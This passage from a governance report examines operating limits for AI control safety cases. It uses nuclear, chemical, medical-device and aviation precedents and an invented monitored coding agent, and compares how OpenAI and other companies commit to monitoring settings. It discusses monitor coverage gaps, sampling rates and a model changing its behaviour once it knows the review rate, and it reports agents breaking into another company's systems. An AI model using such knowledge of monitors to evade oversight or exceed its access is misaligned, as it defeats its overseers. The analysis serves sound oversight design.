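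- the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis covers
- the consequences of such an accident
- the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment
- the consequences of such a malfunction

It also needs approval if the change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result, would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against release, or would depart from the evaluation method used in the safety analysis.

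For the coding agent, moving the threshold from 69 to 70 within an approved range would need no permission, but moving it to 72 would require an amendment. The new build tool that sends no records to the monitor would meet the criterion about malfunctions, because a tenth of harmful sessions would not reach the monitor. Replacing the 200 staged sessions with a different kind of test would be a departure from the method of evaluation. The rule would also apply to reviewers taking longer than before, since the procedures it covers include "assumed operator actions and response times".

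The operator itself decides whether a change meets the criteria, as the NRC explained in 1997. It must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without approval, and report these changes to the NRC at least every 24 months. The operator compares each change with the safety analysis as modified by earlier changes. This would be dangerous for an AI company to copy, because a series of small increases in risk could pass one at a time. A company that always compared the running configuration with the original tested configuration would notice the total increase.

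American chemical plants follow a looser procedure called management of change. It is part of 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), a rule meant to prevent or limit catastrophic releases of dangerous chemicals. DOE's *Management of Change* (2004) reprints the clause on changes, which requires employers to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. CustomsMobile's *Management of change* reproduces the Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, which lists five points that the procedures must address before any change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the necessary revisions to operating procedures, the time it will take, and who must authorise it. Workers whose tasks will change must be trained before the process restarts, according to the copy of the rule in J. J. Keller's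 *Management of change*.

The procedure exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A new valve of the specified type, for example, needs no review. The definition is harder to apply to a monitor, because two versions may have the same name and size but score the same session differently. Such an exemption makes sense for monitors only if the specification includes measured detection and false-alarm rates.

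The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for products that keep changing. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. For a device that uses AI, the plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. After approval, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

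The coding agent's company could write a similar plan for its monitor. The plan might approve in advance any retrained version that, at a threshold of 70, flags at least 90% of staged harmful sessions and no more than 1% of ordinary ones. It should require new staged sessions for each update, because a monitor that staff have repeatedly adjusted to pass the same 200 sessions may do poorly on others. The plan would not cover a monitor built on a different underlying model.

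### The Nimrod safety case

Written procedures do little if nobody uses the safety case to manage risk. In 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire minutes after refuelling in the air and was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published in October 2009. According to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he agreed with the RAF's own inquiry that a hot air duct had ignited the fuel, and he thought the fuel had most likely come from an overflow during refuelling.

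The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the original manufacturers, who took four years over it. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. About 40% of the risks were still not closed or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The review, as quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, called the safety case "virtually worthless" as a safety tool.

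Events outside the document should have led to a reassessment. The RAF had been flying its Nimrods harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The review called this a missed "wake up call". A rule that stopped air-to-air refuelling while a catastrophic fire risk remained open might have saved the crew. So might a rule that required a new assessment after any duct failure.

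Operating limits would have been only a partial remedy, though. The Risktec account traces the accident to design flaws that engineers introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the aircraft was dangerous long before anyone wrote its safety case. If analysts miss a hazard, the limits they derive from their analysis probably won't protect against it.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that front-line operators and maintainers help to write. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming the system was safe, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence has since reviewed and rejected risk cases. Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors checked the process of producing safety cases and neglected their substance. An AI company could make the same mistake by confirming every night that the threshold is still 70 without checking that a flagged session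 reaches a reviewer.

### Operating limits for the coding agent

The invented company has to correct its claim before it writes its limits. Its 171 successes in 200 tests support a success rate of only about 81%, so it now claims at least an 80% chance of stopping harmful code before it goes live.

The threshold range, earlier proposed as 65 to 70, also has to change. Suppose a threshold of 65 flags 1.3% of ordinary sessions. At 10,000 sessions a week, the reviewers would have to read 130 false alarms and about 100 random samples. Ten staged sessions for a weekly test bring the total to 240, the most they can read in 80 hours. A threshold of 68, which flags 1.1%, leaves room for about 20 more, so the company sets the range at 68 to 70.

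| Setting | Operating limit | Check | Action after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor version | Version 3, or an update that meets the approved change plan | Before each session | No new sessions until an approved version is running |
| Alert threshold | 68 to 70 | Every hour | Hold all code not yet live, restore the threshold within an hour and rescore the affected sessions |
| Coverage | At least 99.5% of sessions each day | Daily comparison of the model servers' records with the monitor's | Hold code from unseen sessions; suspend the agent wherever the gap remains after 24 hours |
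| Random samples | At least 1 in 100 unflagged sessions each week | Weekly | Complete the missing reviews within three days or halve the traffic |
| Traffic | At most 5,250 sessions a week per full-time reviewer | Daily, over the past seven days | Cap new sessions the same day |
| Response time | A decision within 12 hours of every alert | Continuous | Hold the flagged code; start no new sessions if ten alerts are overdue |
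| Weekly test with known positives | At least 7 of 10 staged sessions stopped, and at least 62 of the last 80 | Weekly | Suspend the agent within four hours and reassess the safety case |

The company has two full-time reviewers, so its traffic limit is 10,500 sessions a week. At a threshold of 68, the calculation would allow 11,000. The difference is a small margin for weeks with more false alarms than usual, and traffic growth of a little over 5% will use up what remains.

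The coverage limit comes from the claim that the success rate is above 80%. If the monitor covers 99.5% of sessions, the 81% success rate drops by less than half a point and stays above 80%. At 97% coverage, it would drop below 80%. The check uses records from the servers that run the model because they will include sessions from a new build tool even if the team using it forgets to tell the monitor's owners.

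Some of the actions resemble a reactor's automatic protection. The release system holds flagged code until someone decides what to do with it, even if the 24-hour wait has ended. A slow review delays the engineers' work but does not let harmful code through.

The weekly test covers the whole sequence. Staff mix ten staged harmful sessions into the ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers which ones, and make sure that none of the code can go live. If the true success rate is still 85.5%, fewer than seven successes will occur in about 4% of weeks, so the company should expect about two needless suspensions a year. If the rate has fallen to 50%, a single week's test has an 83% chance of revealing it, but if the rate has fallen to 70%, the chance is only 35%. The second condition is there to catch this smaller fall, because eight weeks at 70% would produce fewer than 62 successes out of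 80 about nine times in ten. Eight weeks is a long time for a claim to be false, and a company that couldn't accept the delay would need to stage more sessions and give its reviewers more hours.

Most breaches end when the setting is back within its limit. But after a failed weekly test, or if harmful code reaches live systems, the agent should stay off until somebody outside the engineering team approves a restart. The company will also want temporary exceptions, for instance when a reviewer is ill. ONR tells its inspectors to look out for "temporary" rules that have been in place for a long time, so each exception should have an expiry date and its own justification. An exception might allow 6,000 sessions per reviewer for three days if reviewers from another team take the extra alerts.

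### Linking claims to live measurements

A table like this can show that coverage has dropped to 97% but not which claims have become false as a result. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a software system that links the claims in a safety case to performance indicators and supports partly automated revisions as the measurements change. The method comes from self-driving cars, and the paper demonstrates it on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities.

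*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) had already described the basic step for an emergency braking system on a factory vehicle. Its method turns each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula. After a change, an engineer can query the whole argument, and the tool highlights the evidence that is no longer valid. For the coding agent, one formula could multiply the current coverage by the tested success rate and mark the top claim invalid if the product fell below 80%.

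Such a system may only inform people. In *ACCESS* (2024), engineers decide which parts of the safety case to connect to live data, and software then evaluates those parts constantly but must not take control of the machine, which avoids adding a new source of faults. A claim can therefore turn red on a screen while the machine keeps running, so a dynamic safety case still needs operating limits that specify what stops. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the field, describes a closer connection between machine-learning operations and certification, in which monitoring can trigger new evidence and a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

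Live measurement is weakest where a control safety case most needs it, in estimating how often harmful sessions are missed. According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report whether a system has violated a constraint, without quantifying confidence in the probability of failure. The company can count sessions, alerts and overdue decisions exactly, but not the harmful sessions that everyone missed. The 81% in the formula therefore comes from the original tests and changes only when staff run new ones. A dashboard that recalculates the claim every minute may look more current than the test result it mainly depends on.

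### Where the comparison with older industries fails

AI systems change faster than reactors, though this matters more for some limits than for others. Technical specifications already cover conditions that change within hours, such as a generator failing overnight, but amending the specifications is slow. A company that retrains its monitor every month could not wait months for each approval, but a plan like the FDA's would cover routine retraining. Replacing the agent's underlying model is more serious, because all the company's evidence on how well reviewers recognise harmful sessions would come from the old model's sessions.

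Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, on the grounds that safety cases should be flexible and specific to their context. That is a good reason not to require every AI company to use a threshold of 70 or review 1% of sessions, but it has less force against limits that a company derives from its own safety case and revises with it. The British nuclear regime, for example, requires operating rules even though it leaves the details to the operator.

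A bigger difficulty is that failure rates are poorly known. A nuclear operator can measure coolant pressure directly, and engineers know a good deal about what a given pressure does to a pipe. The company wants to limit the share of real harmful sessions that get through, but it cannot measure that share, so it measures the share of staged ones. Nuclear operators also use substitute measurements, but ONR expects the safety case to define "an unambiguous relationship" between the substitute and the quantity that matters. Nobody can yet define one between staged and real sabotage. Wider margins help if staged sessions are only slightly easier to catch than real ones, but the company cannot know how wide the margins need to be.

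Stopping is usually safer for a company than for a reactor operator. Suspending a coding agent delays some engineering work, whereas a reactor needs cooling even after a shutdown. The company can therefore set shorter deadlines than a nuclear operator would and accept more false stops. This would not hold for an agent that other safety systems depend on, such as one that repairs urgent security flaws.

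The last difference is that no regulator approves the coding agent's limits. An American reactor operator that exceeds a safety limit cannot restart until the NRC agrees, and a British operator cannot alter an approved rule to suit its current practice. The coding agent's company could raise its traffic limit on the day traffic reached it. The company can make this harder by giving the decision to someone whose work does not depend on the agent and by recording the reason for each change. ONR similarly expects compliance records to be evaluated by people independent of those who made them. But the regulator can check that a nuclear site does this, while the coding agent's company could drop its arrangement.

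## Whether company safety frameworks make the settings binding

An AI company can publicly commit to operating limits even if no regulator has to approve them. Its frontier safety framework is the obvious place to do so, because outsiders could then compare the published limits with what the company later did. OpenAI has two such frameworks, and neither gives a figure for monitoring coverage, random sampling, alert thresholds or response times. Since August 2026, the company has published several such figures elsewhere, mostly as descriptions of what it was doing at the time.

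### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It defines two levels for each capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

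To choose safeguards, OpenAI staff work out how the harm could come about and which safeguards would address each route. They decide how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. They put the details in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. An efficacy threshold is much like the coding agent example's claim of an 80% chance of stopping harmful code. The framework has no rule for what happens when a safeguard falls below its threshold, so the threshold is not an operating limit. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It sets no deadline for this and does not have to stop anything in the meantime.

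OpenAI's framework lists five claims that could show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which Buhl and colleagues would class as an argument from inability. Two others, that the model reliably holds human values and that it reliably follows instructions, are arguments from trustworthiness. Only the remaining two are control arguments. They claim that oversight by people and AI will catch the harm, or that the system's design denies the model the access it would need. The framework asks for at least one of the five claims for each plausible route to harm, so OpenAI could comply with evidence of alignment alone. Its monitoring settings would then support no claim, and OpenAI would have no reason under the framework to commit to particular settings.

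If OpenAI does rely on oversight, the framework gives examples of the evidence it might gather. Testers could train an adversarial agent, or pretend to be one, and check that monitors detect the harmful behaviour "with a high recall rate" (recall is the detection rate). Studies could show that reviewers understand the monitor's flags and act on them before significant harm occurs. For monitors that examine activity afterwards, the company could set service-level agreements, or agreed limits on how long the work may take. These examples correspond closely to the coding agent's detection rate, reviewer accuracy and response time. But OpenAI gives no number for any of them and says they "should not be construed as a definitive checklist".

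The wording on security is firmer. For models at the High level, OpenAI "will require" a formal process in which staff authorise, document, test and approve every modification to systems, applications and infrastructure before it takes effect. Changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one approver. A monitor is software, so raising its alert threshold would arguably need the same approval. However, the approvers would still have to know which value the Safeguards Report assumed, and the clause doesn't require them to check.

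A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the reports and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure. The framework is reviewed at least once a year, but there is no deadline for publishing changes. For models above the High level, OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards, but it may redact or summarise that information to protect safety or intellectual property. The documents released with a new model could therefore include an efficacy threshold, but they don't have to.

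OpenAI's framework covers some internal use. One table requires safeguards against misalignment before a model with High cyber capability is deployed internally at large scale. For a model at the High level for AI self-improvement, the table requires only security controls. This is odd, because such a model would presumably do most of its AI research inside the company. A separate table partly addresses this by proposing a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in any of the three categories. However, it lists the report as a "potential response" to a risk that OpenAI is still researching.

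In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the company designated Astra as its first model at that level, for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. OpenAI had stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and readers need to distinguish between the two to determine what binds the company.

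### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework applies to smaller disasters than the older one does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

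One passage comes close to an operating limit. OpenAI says that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The coding agent's company could use such a passage to state that its case fails if the monitor covers fewer than 99.5% of sessions in a day. But OpenAI does not commit to giving the conditions as numbers or to taking a set action when one occurs. For models under the EU's AI Act, it promises to reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate if something has materially undermined the justification, but the model might keep running while it does so.

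Most of the document is in the present tense. OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations", and its tools for monitoring models after launch include classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. These sentences describe what OpenAI does, but not how much of it the company will do in the future. The firmest rule is that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it. But staff decide what is acceptable by weighing all the evidence together, so an outsider would find it hard to show that the company had broken the rule.

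This framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company that adopted the same wording could probably argue either that the coding agent is covered or that it is not.

The procedure for changes is stricter than in the Preparedness Framework. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. But this procedure applies to the framework's text, which contains no alert threshold, so an engineer can raise the threshold without the company having to add an entry to the public changelog.

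### Similar wording at other companies

Earlier policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also left the figures to later documents. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 versions, quotes a commitment from Anthropic to develop "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. This commitment would have obliged Anthropic to write what is effectively a safety case, but it did not specify how much monitoring the case had to describe.

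Google DeepMind's policy stated that, when a model reached "alert thresholds", governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan. Despite the name, these thresholds concern what a model can do in capability tests, not the score at which a monitor sends a session to reviewers. Companies have been more willing to set triggers for capabilities than for the safeguards that follow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. It also noted that companies might update the policies as they learned more.

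### Where the figures appear

OpenAI began publishing its figures in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's post on pacing that month gave a 30-minute target for issuing an alert and said staff were "expected to pause" the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

In October, OpenAI published a sampling rate. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first screen a model's internal activity, and OpenAI then further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes, to catch problems the classifiers missed. Two kinds of activity skip both the classifiers and the sampling and go straight to an AI reviewer: the most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and internal traffic from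 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Suppose that the classifiers miss 50 harmful sessions and that OpenAI picks sessions independently. Cutting this rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the chance that at least one of the 50 goes on to further review from about 92% to about 40%. OpenAI could make that cut without amending either of its frameworks, and outsiders would not know unless it published another post.

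The company announced a third figure in November, for Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that at most 35 seconds pass between an instruction to stop a job and the end of the model's output. This is much shorter than the coding agent's eight hours, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to intervene. Under the August targets, the alert and the decision could together take up to an hour. If OpenAI reduces the 35 seconds to zero, as it intends, the longest total delay will fall by about 1%.

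### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something closer to a binding condition. It argues that developers "should be required" to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was also working on a framework to codify the practice.

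According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and an alert system that can page someone on call and pause a run automatically. The guidelines also call for "blocking thresholds" on how often a model detects that it is being tested, since a model that does so may behave differently outside the test. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

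The Preparedness Framework has no action like an automatic pause. Requiring "high recall" is a much weaker condition, because a monitor that catches 75% of harmful sessions and one that catches 99% might both qualify. The condition would bind a training team only if the safety case set a minimum rate, a way to measure it and a consequence for falling short.

The guidelines also call for several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. By contrast, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company should consider both in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a model that has finished training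 and is used by the company's engineers, as the coding agent is.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. By November, OpenAI had implemented at least one part. Raj reported that it now requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case. When a researcher starts a job, the code requests an ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still authorised. Once a monitoring system or a person has had the job terminated, the software refuses its further requests. It also refuses all requests if Control Room is down.

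That makes approval hard to skip, which improves on a document that engineers may never have read. But the checks Raj describes concern a job's authorisation, which can stay in place when the conditions behind it change. If a monitor stopped covering a tenth of a job's activity, the job would continue until somebody noticed and sent a stop instruction. The same system could also enforce operating limits if the company connected it to them. For the coding agent, it could withdraw authorisation when coverage drops below 99.5% or when a monitor's version number no longer matches the approved one.

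OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, extends the approach beyond training. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. OpenAI also states that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which is effectively 100% coverage, but the statement describes only its current practice. The company adds that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is looser than the Preparedness Framework, which makes the group responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient.

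At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether its protections are sufficient in combination. This is sensible, since a failure in one layer need not cause harm if another layer holds, but it makes any single setting harder to fix. Suppose the coding agent's company adds a restriction that blocks 60% of the harmful code that gets past its monitor and reviewers, and claims that the layers together stop at least 90%. If the layers fail independently, the share m that monitoring and review must stop satisfies

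1 − (1 − m)(1 − 0.6) ≥ 0.9

so m must be at least 75%. If the restriction later blocks only 50%, m must be at least 80%. The minimum for monitoring therefore depends on the state of the other layers, and the safety case has to fix them together. A finding that the combination was sufficient on the day of the review would not tell an engineer how far any one part could weaken.

The table sets OpenAI's documents and announcements side by side.

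| Document or announcement | What it specifies about monitoring | Form of the statement | Internal use | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No figures; staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard | Promises about process, illustrations of monitoring | Large-scale use at High cyber capability; development at Critical | A decision by the company's leadership |
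| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No figures; staff record conditions that could undermine the justification | Mostly description | In some cases | Legal oversight, and publication within 30 days if material |
| Post on pacing, August 2026 | 30 minutes to issue an alert, 30 more to rule out a real problem | Aims and expectations | Training, evaluations and some other uses with tools | No amendment to either framework |
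| Training guidelines, September 2026 | High recall; a deadline for acknowledging alerts | Recommendations | Reinforcement learning only | OpenAI expects them to evolve |
| Monitoring system, October 2026 | Further review of a random 5% of activity that passes screening | Description | Internal Codex traffic goes straight to AI review | No amendment to either framework |
| Control Room, November 2026 | At most 35 seconds from instruction to stop | Description, with a required safety case | Research jobs | No amendment to either framework |
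| Post on managing risk, November 2026 | Monitoring of all internal deployments with tools | Description | Yes | No amendment to either framework |

### How firm a voluntary commitment is

Putting a number into a framework would make it more visible, but the company could still remove it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped a much more prominent commitment, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The exception reflects the argument that a company that stops alone may lose its position to others with weaker safeguards, and that the world may be no safer as a result.

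That argument has some force for a pause in development, which can delay a company by months. It is weaker for an alert threshold or a review rate, because keeping those commitments takes only reviewers' time and some computing power. But OpenAI estimated in its August post that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched, and a company under pressure might well try to save on monitoring.

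OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has its own exception for competition. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than none because they force the company to explain itself, but the exception still makes the level of protection depend partly on what OpenAI's least careful competitor does.

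A company can slow down even when no published limit requires it to. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a delay the company said was unrelated to any safety incident. But OpenAI's summer pause followed a serious incident, and an operating limit is supposed to stop the activity before one happens.

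The same InfoCom article describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each defined capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models. Common standards would remove the disadvantage careful companies now face, which is the best answer to the argument from competition. Altman and Brockman left open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments might have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. If it set minimum levels of monitoring, a company could no longer go below them by revising its framework, unless it left the body or ignored it.

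### Whether to publish the numbers

A company can reasonably leave monitoring figures out of its framework, because monitors change quickly and a number that suits one version may make no sense for the next. Suppose the coding agent's company had publicly promised to keep its alert threshold between 68 and 70, and version 4 of its monitor then scored everything higher. At a threshold of 70, the new version might flag 5% of ordinary sessions, or about 500 a week, when reviewers can read only 240. The company would have to break its promise, delay a better monitor or publish an amendment.

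The company could avoid this by committing to a minimum result and leaving the threshold to its internal limits. A promise to stop at least 80% of staged harmful sessions would still apply after a change of monitor, because it doesn't depend on the scoring scale. The company could then switch to version 4 and raise the threshold to 85, if tests showed that the result still held. But the company writes the staged sessions, and if they became easier over time, a less effective monitor could still meet the 80% minimum. The promise should therefore also cover the tests, for instance by requiring people outside the engineering team to write a share of them and replace them regularly.

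Staff may also start working to the published minimum. A company that reads one in 100 unflagged sessions and publishes a minimum of one in 200 could halve its reviews and still comply. Haddon-Cave's complaint about Nimrod, that auditors checked the process and neglected the substance, applies to published limits too. The safety case needs to justify the minimum, so that readers can see what would fail below it. Publishing the current value next to the minimum also helps, because readers could then see the margin shrink before the company reached the limit. If the company published no number, staff would have no target to work to, but outsiders could not tell whether monitoring had halved.

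The objection most specific to AI is that a misaligned model, or a person misusing one, might behave differently after learning the published review rate. How serious this is depends on which setting is published. Publishing that reviewers read a random 5% of sessions should do little to weaken the reviews, because nobody can tell from the rate which sessions will be read. A list of the places a monitor doesn't cover would be far more sensitive, and nobody should publish one. Publishing a minimum rate also reveals less than publishing the actual rate, which may be well above the minimum.

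Keeping a number out of a public document does not necessarily keep it from the model. An agent that works on a company's own code may be able to read the monitor's configuration unless staff have restricted its access, which they need to do whether or not the company publishes anything. OpenAI has already released a sampling rate, an alert target and a stopping time, so it evidently considers some of these figures safe to share. The risk of informing the model is therefore mostly a reason to choose carefully which figures to publish.

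For sensitive settings, a company could disclose its limits to an outside assessor, who would report whether the company kept to them. OpenAI has part of this arrangement. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Depending on what each assessment needs, these assessors may receive access to models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI says the initial work will complement its safety cases for training and internal use. In thezvi's view, the access falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

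The terms for Apollo, which will publish two reports, show how an assessor might handle confidential figures. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to attest. Under similar terms, an assessor could state that a company had broken its limit on coverage without revealing the limit.

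Apollo's assignment is somewhat different and includes assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was covertly working against its developers' intentions. Its findings will be evidence about the monitoring configuration it examined. To make a setting binding, the company would also have to give the assessor its limits in advance and a continuing record of the values in use. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, so someone else would have to detect any increase in a threshold after that.

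## Which changes require a new evaluation

A test of a monitor describes the monitor as it was at the time, so a company that keeps changing its systems needs a rule for when to test again. The rule might require a new test at a set interval, such as every six months, or after certain events: a rise in the model's capabilities, a new use for the model, an incident, or a change to a safeguard, such as a higher alert threshold or a cheaper monitor.

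A control safety case most needs a rule for when changes to safeguards require a new evaluation, because its argument depends on them. The EU's code of practice and the companies' frameworks cover new capabilities in much more detail than safeguards. Their safeguard provisions mostly require action after a safeguard has become less effective, which a company may not discover until it tests the safeguard again.

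### What the update clauses cover

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of triggers. AI companies can sign this code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined".

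The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the company itself listed in the report, as one that would void the justification, has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, or the tools and access it has have changed materially.
- People use the model in a materially different way, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
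- New developments cast doubt on the earlier evaluations.

The company must finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. If the company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must complete a full risk assessment and the update before releasing the change.

The table compares the Code with OpenAI's frameworks and with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

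| Trigger | EU Code | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | New Model Report every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions | A decision every six months on whether to update the report, with exemptions | Periodic review of the framework |
| Capability | Material change in capabilities, tendencies or access | Material change in capabilities | New or materially greater capabilities that could undermine the justification |
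| New use | Material change in use or integration | New use or integration, if it materially increases risk | First external deployment of a new model |
| Incident | Serious incidents and near misses | Serious incidents | Lessons from incidents feed into further analysis |
| Safeguard | A materially less effective safeguard leads to a review of the whole framework | Evidence that safeguards are not working leads to a review (Preparedness Framework) | Safety case may be updated if necessary (2025 wording) |

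Scheduled reports should catch changes that the other triggers miss, but exemptions weaken this safeguard. Under the Code, a company can skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last one. A company that loosened its monitoring during those six months but left its model unchanged could use that exemption, unless the looser monitoring had also materially undermined the company's justification.

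OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar exemption for models whose capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI also promises only to "determine whether to update the Model Report" every six months. However, this document is a public summary, and the fuller framework written for the EU may be stricter.

OpenAI's clause on new uses has a different weakness. It applies if a new use or integration would "materially increase risk", so staff have to estimate the added risk before they know whether the clause requires an evaluation. A quick preliminary check would solve this. The Code requires such checks, which it calls lighter-touch evaluations, at trigger points that each company defines and justifies in its own framework. These trigger points might be based on time, computing power or the number of users. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run evaluations of this kind.

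Samwald and colleagues mention safeguards that have become "materially less effective", but as grounds for reassessing the company's framework. That reassessment covers whether the framework's procedures suit the risks and whether staff have followed them, and it doesn't require the company to test the monitor again. A company could reasonably conclude that a much weaker monitor also undermines its Model Report, since the five grounds are only examples and the Code is meant to be read in light of its purpose. For a slightly weaker monitor, the answer depends on what the company considers material.

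The rules for American reactors and for medical devices require someone to assess a change's effect before it is made. An AI company could get much the same result under the Code by listing a breach of its operating limits among the conditions that would void its justification. A breach would then be an explicit reason to update the Model Report under the first of the five grounds, with no need to argue about whether it was material.

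### How firmly companies commit to updates

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They judged only the text of each framework, and scored wording such as "may consider" lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked the results for consistency.

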